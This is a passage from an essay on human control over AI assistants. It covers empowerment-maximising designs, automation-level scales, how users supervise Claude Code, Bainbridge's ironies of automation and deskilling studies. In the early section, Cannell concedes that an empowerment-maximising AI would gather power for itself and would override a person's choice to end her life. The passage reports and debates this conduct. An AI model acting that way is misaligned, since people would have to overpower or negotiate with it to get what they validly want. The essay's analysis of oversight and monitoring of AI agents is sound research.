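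Cannell adds that a selfish AI system would seek the same things for itself. In his view, it would differ from the helpful system mainly in whose empowerment it maximises, so nearly any technical obstacle to building the helpful one would hold back the selfish one too. He concedes that the helpful system would also start by gathering power for itself, so people might be unable to tell which kind they had from what it said or did.

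Tarsney's theorem limits how far the argument can go, because many choices close some possibilities while opening others.

People also want things that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues mention a family that chooses to have a child, which leaves it far fewer places to go on holiday. Commenters on Cannell's post mentioned tourists on a deep-sea submarine trip and protesters who choose to be tied to a tree. An assistant designed only to keep people's options open would discourage all of these choices, and would encourage people to save money and never spend it. One commenter cited the hovering copilot as evidence that this happens in practice.

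Cannell replied that the game is too short to show how an agent maximizing empowerment would act over longer periods. If the craft had limited fuel and the crew had years of work ahead, landing safely would keep the most options open. He is right about the craft, but only because landing there leads to more options later. His reply doesn't address the case of someone who wants a child for its own sake and accepts having permanently fewer options.

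Cannell also argued that many apparent sacrifices exchange one kind of empowerment for another. The submarine trip, for example, gives the tourists a story to tell their friends. For short-term pleasures, he would have the AI system learn what people like and use empowerment only for the long term, which is why his title says "almost". The commenter answered that it is hard to say where the long term starts. An AI system that doesn't look far enough ahead would hover over people, while looking too far ahead would lead it to hoard. Having a child isn't a short-term pleasure either, so the AI system would wrongly judge it by empowerment instead of by what people like.

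Another commenter, JenniferRM, asked what the system would do if a person eventually decided to end her life. Cannell accepted that it would try to prevent this, and argued that any AI system that fully shared human values would do the same. JenniferRM replied that the approach has failed if people have to overpower the system or negotiate with it to get something they might validly want, an objection that applies to smaller decisions too.

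Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids part of this problem. It counts the chance of reaching a goal, so a robot that never let anyone finish anything would score badly. But the robot also values people's later power, so it has some reason to delay any choice that can't be undone.

### When the machine is better than the person

An assistant can also widen a person's options in a task where she has little left to contribute, as has happened in chess. In 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov explained in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

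In 2005, an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were better at directing the machines' analysis and deciding which results to trust. At that stage, people could still contribute abilities that the engine lacked, mainly ones other than skill at chess.

Chess engines are now far stronger than any human player. Players in international correspondence chess may use engines and have days to think about each move, and at the top level they draw nearly all their games. A player still has outcome control, because she could send a losing move. But her results would probably change very little if she always sent the engine's first choice.

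In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that had tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

Whether people and an AI system together outperformed the better of the two alone depended on which was better at the task. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI system 73%, and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task seem to be better at judging when to rely on the AI system. Combinations also tended to do worse than the better of the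 two alone on decision tasks. They did better on creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, but only about a tenth of the results came from these.

The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so they provide little direct evidence about current systems. If the pattern has held, more tasks will have moved from the first group, where people improve the result, to the second as AI systems improved. The study by Ellis and colleagues can't show whether this happened, because it compared two assistants and did not test an AI system working alone.

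We can judge what the person contributes to any such team by asking how the outcome would change without them. Accuracy would fall from 90% to 73% with the birds, but rise from 69% to 73% with the hotel reviews. Du and colleagues ran a version of this test with simulated players of *Lunar Lander*. A clumsy player that pressed the wrong button 30% of the time landed 12% of the time alone and 31% of the time with its best empowerment copilot. A player that did nothing landed only 10% of the time, even with the best copilot for it, so the clumsy player was contributing a good deal. With the best ordinary copilot, the clumsy player landed 8.5% of the time, worse than it did alone.

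These comparisons leave out any skill that people lose by relying on the machine. They also come from tasks with a fixed goal, such as winning a game or identifying a bird, where the person contributes only skill. In most uses of a tool, the user also sets the goal. A coding assistant, for example, has no particular program to write without a programmer to choose one.

We can test whether a person's goals make a difference by asking what would happen if someone with different goals took her place. Suppose one head nurse wants fewer night shifts and another wants longer breaks. If the software gives each the rota she asked for, both have control over the schedule, even if neither could have improved on it by hand. Neither has control if they both get the same rota.

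## Whether human control and machine autonomy trade off on one scale

Engineers have long rated automation on one-dimensional scales, with the person in charge at one end and the machine at the other. On these scales, a head nurse who has software do nearly all the work of making a rota would count as having little control, even if she got exactly the rota she asked for.

### Ten levels of automation

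*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people operate underwater vehicles by remote control, introduced the best-known of these scales. The table shortens the wording now commonly used for its ten levels and applies them to the nurse. The last column again assumes that she has three rotas of her own, that the software finds 200 (including her three), and that she has time to compare them all.

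| Level | What the computer does | The nurse's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Her own 3 rotas (1.6 bits) |
| 2 | Offers every option | 200 rotas (7.6 bits) |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | 5 on a shortlist or her own 3 (3 bits) |
| 4 | Suggests one | The suggestion or her own 3 (2 bits) |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if she approves | Yes or no (1 bit) |
| 6 | Carries it out unless she vetoes it in time | Yes or no, if she is quick (up to 1 bit) |
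| 7 | Acts, then tells her | None |
| 8 | Acts, and tells her only if she asks | None |
| 9 | Acts, and tells her only if it decides to | None |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores her | None |

Each step up the scale gives the computer more of the deciding or leaves the nurse with less say, so her decision control falls as automation rises. This trade-off comes from how the scale is defined, not from an empirical finding about people and machines. Her outcome control, however, rises sharply at level 2, is still higher at level 4 than it was with no help, and falls below its starting point only when all she can do is accept or refuse.

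From level 7 upwards, the computer has already acted, and the levels differ mainly in what the nurse learns about it. What she learns can still affect her control later, because if she hears about a bad rota, she can ask for a different one next month.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman reports in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people took the levels. Many other scales have followed. The US Society of Automotive Engineers rates cars from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car can drive itself in any conditions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Feng and colleagues' five-level scale for AI agents, which is based on the user's role. At the top level, the user can read the agent's activity logs but can't give it instructions or change what it does.

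*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) applied that scale to 30 agents and found that the level can vary widely within one product. Ordinary chat may be at level 1, while a "deep research" mode in the same product is between levels 3 and 5. Users of five of the 30 agents can't easily intervene between sending a request and getting the result. That is a finding about particular products, unlike the claim that users of level 5 agents have no control, which is true by the scale's definition.

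### Rating four stages separately

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, rate automation separately at four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do and carrying out the choice. For example, an AI purchasing agent might collect details of 200 video-conferencing products, score them against the firm's needs and place the order, but leave the choice of product to the office manager. No single level describes this agent well, because its automation is high at every stage except the choice.

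Shneiderman objects that the model by Parasuraman and colleagues still implies that full automation is the goal. This seems unfair, because they present it as a way to decide which functions to automate and how far. They also warn that automation changes people's work and can require them to coordinate in new ways. But the model keeps the trade-off, because each of its stages has its own scale from human to machine control.

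Separate ratings can also make a person's control look safer than it is. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Fifty professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with an AI coding agent, which the researchers had randomly assigned to favour one option when there was a judgement call. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, the agent and the analysts happening to share the same views can't explain this result. The analysts still made the choice themselves, but an agent that does the earlier stages of the work can strongly influence what they choose.

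### Shneiderman's two axes

Shneiderman replaces the single line with two axes, one for the level of automation and one for the level of human control. A design can then be high on both. He compares four ways of giving pain medication to a patient after surgery:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, within fixed limits | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the machine uses sensors and patient data to choose a suitable dose |
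| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The machine chooses doses from the time of day, activity and sensor readings |

The trigger matters because the sensors can't assess how much pain the patient feels. Even the simple version needs a lock, since a patient with unlimited control could overdose. The lock typically blocks further doses for 6 to 10 minutes and caps the total over 1 to 4 hours.

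A phone camera is one of his examples of a design that is high on both axes. The camera sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands, while the user decides what to photograph and when. The screen previews the picture, so she can see the effect of her choices before she takes it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the friend behind it, she can override it by touching her friend's face on the screen.

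In an automatic lift, passengers choose the floor, and the machinery handles the doors, the speed and which car to send. In a building with 16 floors, a passenger can choose among 15 other floors, or about 3.9 bits. She had the same choice when she told a human operator where to go. Automation left her control unchanged but removed all of the operator's, so whether "human control" fell depends on which human we mean.

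An airbag is a harder case because it has to inflate a fraction of a second after a crash begins, which is too fast for anyone to make a decision. So Shneiderman places airbags at high automation and low human control, along with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. People can control an airbag only beforehand, when engineers decide how severe a crash must be to trigger it and test that it works.

An airbag makes a driver more likely to survive, which is a gain in goal attainment. It takes no decision away from her, because she couldn't act in the fraction of a second in which it deploys anyway. High-speed trading does take decisions away from people, who used to trade at their own pace. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that trading algorithms could destabilise a market before traders can react, which would make the traders' authority meaningless. Shneiderman points out that market managers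 can often use the trading logs to repair the damage afterwards, so people keep some control over the final outcome even though they have none during the crash.

### Whether the two axes measure the same kind of control

A defender of the single scale could reply that Shneiderman's two axes measure different kinds of control. His automation axis mostly tracks control over decisions in the moment, such as where a camera focuses, while his human-control axis mostly tracks control over settings and goals, such as what to photograph. Both can be high, but that does not show that the trade-off over each decision has gone away. Either the camera sets the focus or the photographer does, and the more of these decisions the camera makes, the fewer are left for her.

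Shneiderman's framework still holds despite this objection, because its purpose is to separate human control from machine autonomy. Most photographers care about the picture, not the aperture. If they saw control and autonomy only as a single scale, they might refuse useful automation for fear of losing control of the picture.

The single scale also implies that the only remedy for a machine that does too much is to automate less. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system, MCAS, that relied on one sensor and contributed to two fatal crashes. Shneiderman notes that the manual didn't describe MCAS and that pilots weren't trained to override it. Boeing could have given pilots more control without reducing the automation, by telling them about the system and training them to switch it off. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) accordingly treats over-automation and over-control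 as separate failures, each with its own risks.

We think this reply succeeds, but it shows only that high automation and high human control are compatible. Whether a product has both depends on whether its settings determine the outcome and whether the user can see when to change them. Shneiderman acknowledges that no one has yet developed objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, people can place the same product in different quadrants. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) rates a word processor with a spell-checker low on both axes, while Shneiderman cites spell-checking as a task that designers have carefully automated to preserve the user's control.

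The framework also doesn't specify whose control counts as human control. Shneiderman hopes that by 2040 self-driving cars will combine high automation with high human control. But he expects drivers to need less control as regional centres, similar to air-traffic control, supervise thousands of cars. People outside the car would then have much of the human control.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use driverless taxis to argue that autonomy reduces human control or oversight. They observe that such a taxi would be of little use if passengers had to specify every manoeuvre. A passenger who names a destination does have less control than if she drove herself, but about as much as in an ordinary taxi. The taxi driver is the one who has lost control, as with the lift.

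### How people supervise a coding agent

Coding agents offer evidence on how people divide these kinds of control. Anthropic analyzed the use of its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that people decide what to build and the agent decides how. A separate Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), examined how users supervise the agent while it works. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user had turned on automatic approval.

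People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The rate of interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

On the ten-level scale, these users are moving from level 5, where the computer waits for approval, to roughly level 6 or 7. They step in more often while the agent is working, even though a higher level should mean less human control. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how they supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong.

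Interruptions could therefore have risen partly because users replaced one kind of intervention with another. Someone who used to refuse a bad command now has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start, since people who found the agent hard to manage might have given up earlier.

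When users interrupt an agent more often, they may be catching a larger or smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose the agent makes a mistake worth correcting in 10% of turns, and a user interrupts only to correct these mistakes. When she is new, she interrupts in 5% of turns and catches half of them. If she later interrupts in 9% of turns and the tasks are no harder, she catches 90%. But if she has moved on to tasks where the agent makes such mistakes in 20% of turns, she catches only 45%, although she interrupts nearly twice as often as before.

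Users' reasons for interrupting are also mixed evidence. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users wanted to take the next step themselves in 7% of cases and changed their requirements in 5%. Users who change the requirements are clearly exercising control over the goal. Users who correct the agent are exercising control too, but they wouldn't have needed to if it had done what they wanted.

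Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session with their coding agent to 3.3 times, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean less control. The staff may have had less to correct, and a user who sees no reason to stop an agent can still do so.

Counting interruptions also leaves out what users do after the agent stops. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes auditing an agent's work afterwards from monitoring it in real time and steering it. *SWE-chat* (2026), which uses separate data from Claude Code users, found that users interrupted the agent between 3.5% and 5.2% of the time, depending on how much of the code it wrote. But they pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, even when they relied on the agent for all the code. These users were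 not passive, though frequent pushback also suggests that the agent often failed to do what they wanted.

An agent can return decisions to the user by asking questions. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, accounting for 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. *SWE-chat* found that agents stopped to ask far less often, at about 3%, and less often than users interrupted them. The two studies therefore disagree about how much users can rely on the agent to consult them.

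Counting approvals measures human control no better than counting interruptions does. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve actions as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than its settings suggest. According to ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由*, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% stopped a clearly dangerous command. Most real requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

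The same users refuse 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of single requests. If the agent always obeys the answer, each answer to a plan determines about 0.96 bits of what happens next, and each answer to a single request about 0.19 bits. This difference is what we would expect if people use their control mainly to decide what the agent should do and leave most of the steps to it. However, a session may contain many more requests than plans, and bits don't measure importance.

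Anthropic has since changed the product in that direction. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that from 14 August 2026, new sessions on three of its subscription plans would by default run in a mode where a classifier checks the agent's actions. ITmedia reports that when the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user, and that manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. New users who approve nothing by hand may now just have kept the default, so the February figures can't be used to judge how much autonomy today's new users choose to give the agent.

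## How automation weakens the people who supervise it

A programmer who lets a coding agent work without approving each action can still interrupt it, but that only helps if she notices its mistakes and knows what to do about them. People learn to do both mainly by writing code themselves, which the agent now does for her.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the same problem in factories and cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Her paper is mainly about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and people stayed on to watch the computers. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (2012), Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues used case studies from three fields to find where the ironies on her list persist. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post, applies her list to office workers who monitor AI agents.

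### What the designer leaves for the operator

Bainbridge begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient and wants to eliminate them. He automates everything he can and leaves the operator the tasks he can't think how to automate. She ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and he may have given little thought to how she will do them.

She also has to watch the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced. Both duties are harder than the routine work that has been automated, and they require skills she used to keep up by doing that work.

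Suppose a plant has 1,000 disturbances a year, of which 990 are routine and 10 are hard. An operator working by hand corrects 99% of the routine ones and 80% of the hard ones, so she fails about 12 times a year. The firm then installs a controller that corrects every routine disturbance and passes her the hard ones. Her success rate falls from almost 99% to 80%, although her skill hasn't changed. The plant now has two failures a year. If lack of practice then lowers her success rate to 40%, the plant has six failures a year, which is about half as many as before automation but three times as many as if she had kept her skill.

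### Skill, awareness, vigilance and checking

Bainbridge gives several reasons why such an operator might fail, one of which is loss of skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and sends it back and forth around the target. Manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner. She may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from misjudging her own last adjustment. She usually takes over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

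Operators' knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, and they acquire it only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

Even a perfectly skilled operator can fail if she doesn't know what the plant is doing at that moment. People who control a process by hand keep a running mental picture of it, made up of predictions and plans instead of raw readings. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator who takes over from a computer in an emergency may not have that long. The computer may also have hidden a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer could.

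Automation doesn't always reduce awareness. Bainbridge cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning less in abnormal flying conditions but more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. Johannsen and Rouse suggested that the autopilot freed the pilots to think in an emergency.

Even operators who know the plant well struggle to stay vigilant. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Something similar has happened with coding agents. Few of the paid testers who approved Claude Code's actions by hand stopped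 a dangerous command, and many users now rely by default on a classifier to check the actions instead.

Even an alert and skilled operator can't check some of a computer's decisions. Firms often install a computer because it decides faster than people can and takes more into account. The operator can't follow all its decisions as it makes them, so she can judge only whether they seem acceptable. But if the firm installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why her judgement should settle the matter. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task and argues that if people must monitor the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a pace they can follow, even if this is less efficient. In one study she cites, operators performed worse with a computer's help because they made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer.

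These problems need different remedies. Practice on a simulator can restore a skill, but it can't make an operator aware of what the plant has been doing for the past hour, keep her alert at night or let her check thousands of calculations a second.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris descended from 35,000 feet into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes. All 228 people on board died (AeroSafety World, 2012). According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigators, ice crystals had blocked the aircraft's pitot probes, which measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The measured speeds then disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected.

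The flight controls also switched to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections. In normal mode, an Airbus stops the pilot from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls, which happens when the wings meet the air too steeply to hold it up. In alternate law, the pilots have to avoid a stall themselves.

Until then, the autopilot had held the aircraft's course and height while the computers guarded against a stall. The crew now had to do both jobs at an altitude where pilots rarely fly by hand and without reliable speed readings. Two copilots were at the controls because the captain had left the cockpit before the trouble began, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

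The BEA found that the crew's control inputs destabilised the flight path. The crew didn't connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and were late to notice that the aircraft had left its path. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that they failed to recognise the stall and lacked training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

The crew therefore lacked both skill and awareness. They hadn't trained for this kind of flying, so they may never have had the skill, rather than having lost it. An alarm sounds when the autopilot disconnects, so poor vigilance doesn't explain how the emergency began. Pilots flying by hand would have lost the same speed readings, but they would already have known how the aircraft was responding to the controls.

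Automation wasn't the only cause. AVweb reports that Airbus and Air France knew the probes could ice up and had begun to modify them, but had not yet modified this aircraft's, and that the European regulator had not made the change compulsory. One crash can't show whether autopilots make flying more dangerous overall, because accident reports don't include the accidents that autopilots prevent.

### When the automation works and when it fails

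A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. While the automation worked, people generally performed better with more of it. The average rank correlation was 0.51, where 1 would mean that performance always rose with the degree of automation. When the automation broke down and people had to do the task themselves, those who had been using more of it generally did worse, with a correlation of −0.34 based on nine experiments.

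The drop after a breakdown was most consistent where the automation had moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. The correlation in those cases was −0.90, though it came from only two experiments. This result suggests that people who may have to take over should keep making some of the choices.

All of these correlations compare rankings, so they show the direction of the effect but not how much worse people did. Most participants were students who had learned the task for the experiment and had no long-practised skill to lose, so their difficulty after a breakdown more likely came from not knowing the state of the system. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis selected its experiments reasonably, but they doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree.

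### Doctors who use AI on some days

Some of the best-known evidence on people with long-practised skills comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors use it to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as they look. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how well doctors who regularly used such software performed without it, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

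Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off at random by date. The study covers 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months after. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period.

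Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran a different test in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before using AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
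|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors found adenomas less often with the software than they had before they started using it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps they relied on the software so much that it couldn't make up for their own lapses, or perhaps something else lowered detection both with and without it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues list this as a possible confounder. They also note that detection fell most at the centres with the highest initial rates, so the falls may partly reflect regression to the mean,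 the tendency for more ordinary results to follow unusually good ones. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

Even if AI caused the fall, doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience seem unlikely to have forgotten how to recognize an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on the software made the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. That would be a loss of vigilance more than of skill, and doctors might recover from it quickly.

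The Norwegian results are consistent with a quick recovery. After the software was gone, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower than before they used it, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A fall as large as the Polish one is outside that range, although the two studies counted different things. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that the effect may disappear over time after doctors stop using AI. But their own study could have missed a loss of skill among the less experienced doctors. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the group had gained about two years' experience by then, which could have hidden some of the loss.

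*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline in unassisted detection, and some improvement among doctors who were already good at it. The study took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors is therefore possible but unproven.

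### Skills that people never acquire

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, as Bainbridge's concern about later generations would suggest. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied programmers learning Trio with or without AI. Trio is a library for the programming language Python, used to write asynchronous programs, which can work on one task while waiting for another. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers, and all of them knew Python but none knew Trio. Each completed two coding tasks with Trio and then took a quiz.

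In an experiment by Anthropic researchers, engineers who used AI scored an average of 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code by hand. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. The largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about debugging, or finding out why code is wrong, which is the skill a person needs to supervise a coding agent.

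How the engineers used the AI seemed to affect their scores. InfoQ reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it generate the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose how to use it, and the ones who wanted to learn may have both asked more questions and remembered more. The experiment also covered less than half an hour of work with one library, so it can't show how much skill a programmer would lack after several years of using AI.

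Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI system for help. The researchers varied the cost of asking, and people asked more often when it was lower. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. People who tried harder to solve the puzzles on their own improved more, in a statistical model that separated initial ability from later gains. But people chose whether to ask, so those already struggling with the puzzles might have both asked for more help and improved less.

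Wu and colleagues also found that predictions based on people's results with AI overestimated how well they would do without it. A firm that judges its staff by their work with AI may overestimate them in the same way. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI use mostly show people using skills they already have, and show little about whether they are learning new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale.

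*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tried to measure this on a larger scale by following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025. It looked for a signature of AI use in their practice records. Among most users, a stronger signature was associated with slower growth in skill, but this was not true of users linked to the rosters of two elite contests. The paper explains this exception by arguing that contestants have to qualify with skill of their own, which selects people who use AI to supplement their practice and excludes those who use it to replace practice. These are correlations in past records, but they fit the experimental finding that results vary with how people use the AI.

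### Control that nobody gains

When the firm in the earlier example installed its controller, control over the routine disturbances passed from the operator to the machine. When she later lost skill, she lost control that the machine didn't gain. Suppose the controller has failed and she needs to move the pressure up or down. When she was in practice, she moved it the way she wanted 99% of the time. If errors are equally likely in both directions, that gives her 0.92 bits of control. After years of watching the controller, she succeeds 80% of the time and has 0.28 bits. The failed controller has no control in either case, so their total control falls by 0.64 bits.

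The same thing happened on Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots couldn't control the aircraft well enough to save it.

This can happen even when everyone has the same goal. The pilots, the airline and the manufacturer all wanted the aircraft to reach Paris. The simulations in which an AI agent with the same goals increased a human's POWER couldn't show this kind of loss, because the simulated human never got out of practice.

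Automation can still be positive-sum overall if the machine adds more control than people lose. For example, a controller might hold the pressure at levels no operator could have managed by hand, and let the plant's engineers choose among them. But because the operator has lost skill, there is less total control than there would be with the same controller and a practised operator.

Sometimes another party benefits when operators lose skill. If a firm's staff can no longer run the plant by hand, the maker of the automated controller can charge more for repairs, because the firm can't credibly threaten to do without the controller. This gives the maker more power over the firm, but the operators would have lost just as much skill if the maker had gone out of business.

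Loss of skill also makes an off switch less useful. A pilot can disconnect the autopilot at any time, but that gives her control only if she can fly the aircraft. A firm can likewise keep every formal right to overrule an AI system while its staff become less able to use those rights. A scale that rates automation by who is allowed to decide would not measure this loss.

### Keeping people in practice

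Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that is not feasible. Operators may want this practice more than their employers want them to have it. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge thinks training should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Written procedures don't cover those faults either, and employers expect operators to handle them. She finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

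Regular practice without AI may not be enough to keep doctors' detection rates from falling. After the Polish centres introduced their software, doctors still performed nearly half of their examinations (648 of 1,382) without it. If AI caused the fall in detection, that practice didn't prevent it. Reduced vigilance would explain such a fall better than skill lost through lack of practice.

Another approach is to design AI tools so that people keep thinking while they use them. For example, a coding assistant could answer conceptual questions before offering finished code. The assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained, which stops writing where the programmer has a decision to make, might also help. However, their experiment didn't measure whether users kept or gained skill. A drawback of such designs is that people may have to work more slowly than the AI system could.

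One could also reply that losing a skill doesn't matter if nobody needs it any more. A shopkeeper who has forgotten long division can borrow another calculator if hers breaks. Bainbridge accepts part of this argument. She would have a process shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. She also thinks only an automatic response will work when a failure develops within seconds, so an operator's manual skill would be no use there.

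We think the reply succeeds where there is a reliable fallback and nobody needs the skill in order to judge the machine's work. Some of the most important cases don't meet these conditions. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a programmer who can't debug code will struggle to tell whether an agent's code works. Skill can also matter to people for its own sake. Bainbridge notes that it is a large part of a worker's status, and that jobs that carry responsibility but give workers no chance to maintain the skills they need for it are among the worst.

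Where people still need the skill, employers have less reason to pay for training as the machine improves. In the plant with 10 hard disturbances a year, training that kept the operator's success rate at 80% instead of 40% would prevent four failures. If a better controller left her only one hard disturbance a year, the same training would prevent 0.4 failures. She would also get a tenth of the practice on the job, so she would need more training. Bainbridge calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

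## Delegating to an agent that knows more

A person who can't check a decision may still gain by leaving it to someone who knows more. Patients let surgeons decide where to cut, and a firm may let an AI system decide how much computing capacity to rent. In economics, the principal delegates a task and the agent carries it out. Agency loss is the difference between what the agent does and what the principal would want done if she knew what the agent knows.

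### Hidden information and hidden action

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) distinguishes two advantages an agent can have over a principal. Hidden information is something the agent already knows, and the principal doesn't, when the principal engages it. For example, the seller of a used car knows whether it is defective, but the buyer doesn't. Hidden action is what the agent does after being engaged that the principal can't observe, such as how hard an employee works.

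Their example of hidden action is a miner whose find is worth either $2,000 or $500. The chance of the larger find is two in three if he works hard and one in three if he doesn't. His employer sees only what he finds. If his pay is fixed, he gains nothing by working hard, so he doesn't, and she can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find is enough to make him work hard, and she can then expect about $1,433 after paying it. She could have expected $1,500 if he had worked hard without the bonus, so the bonus reduces her expected loss from $500 to about $67.

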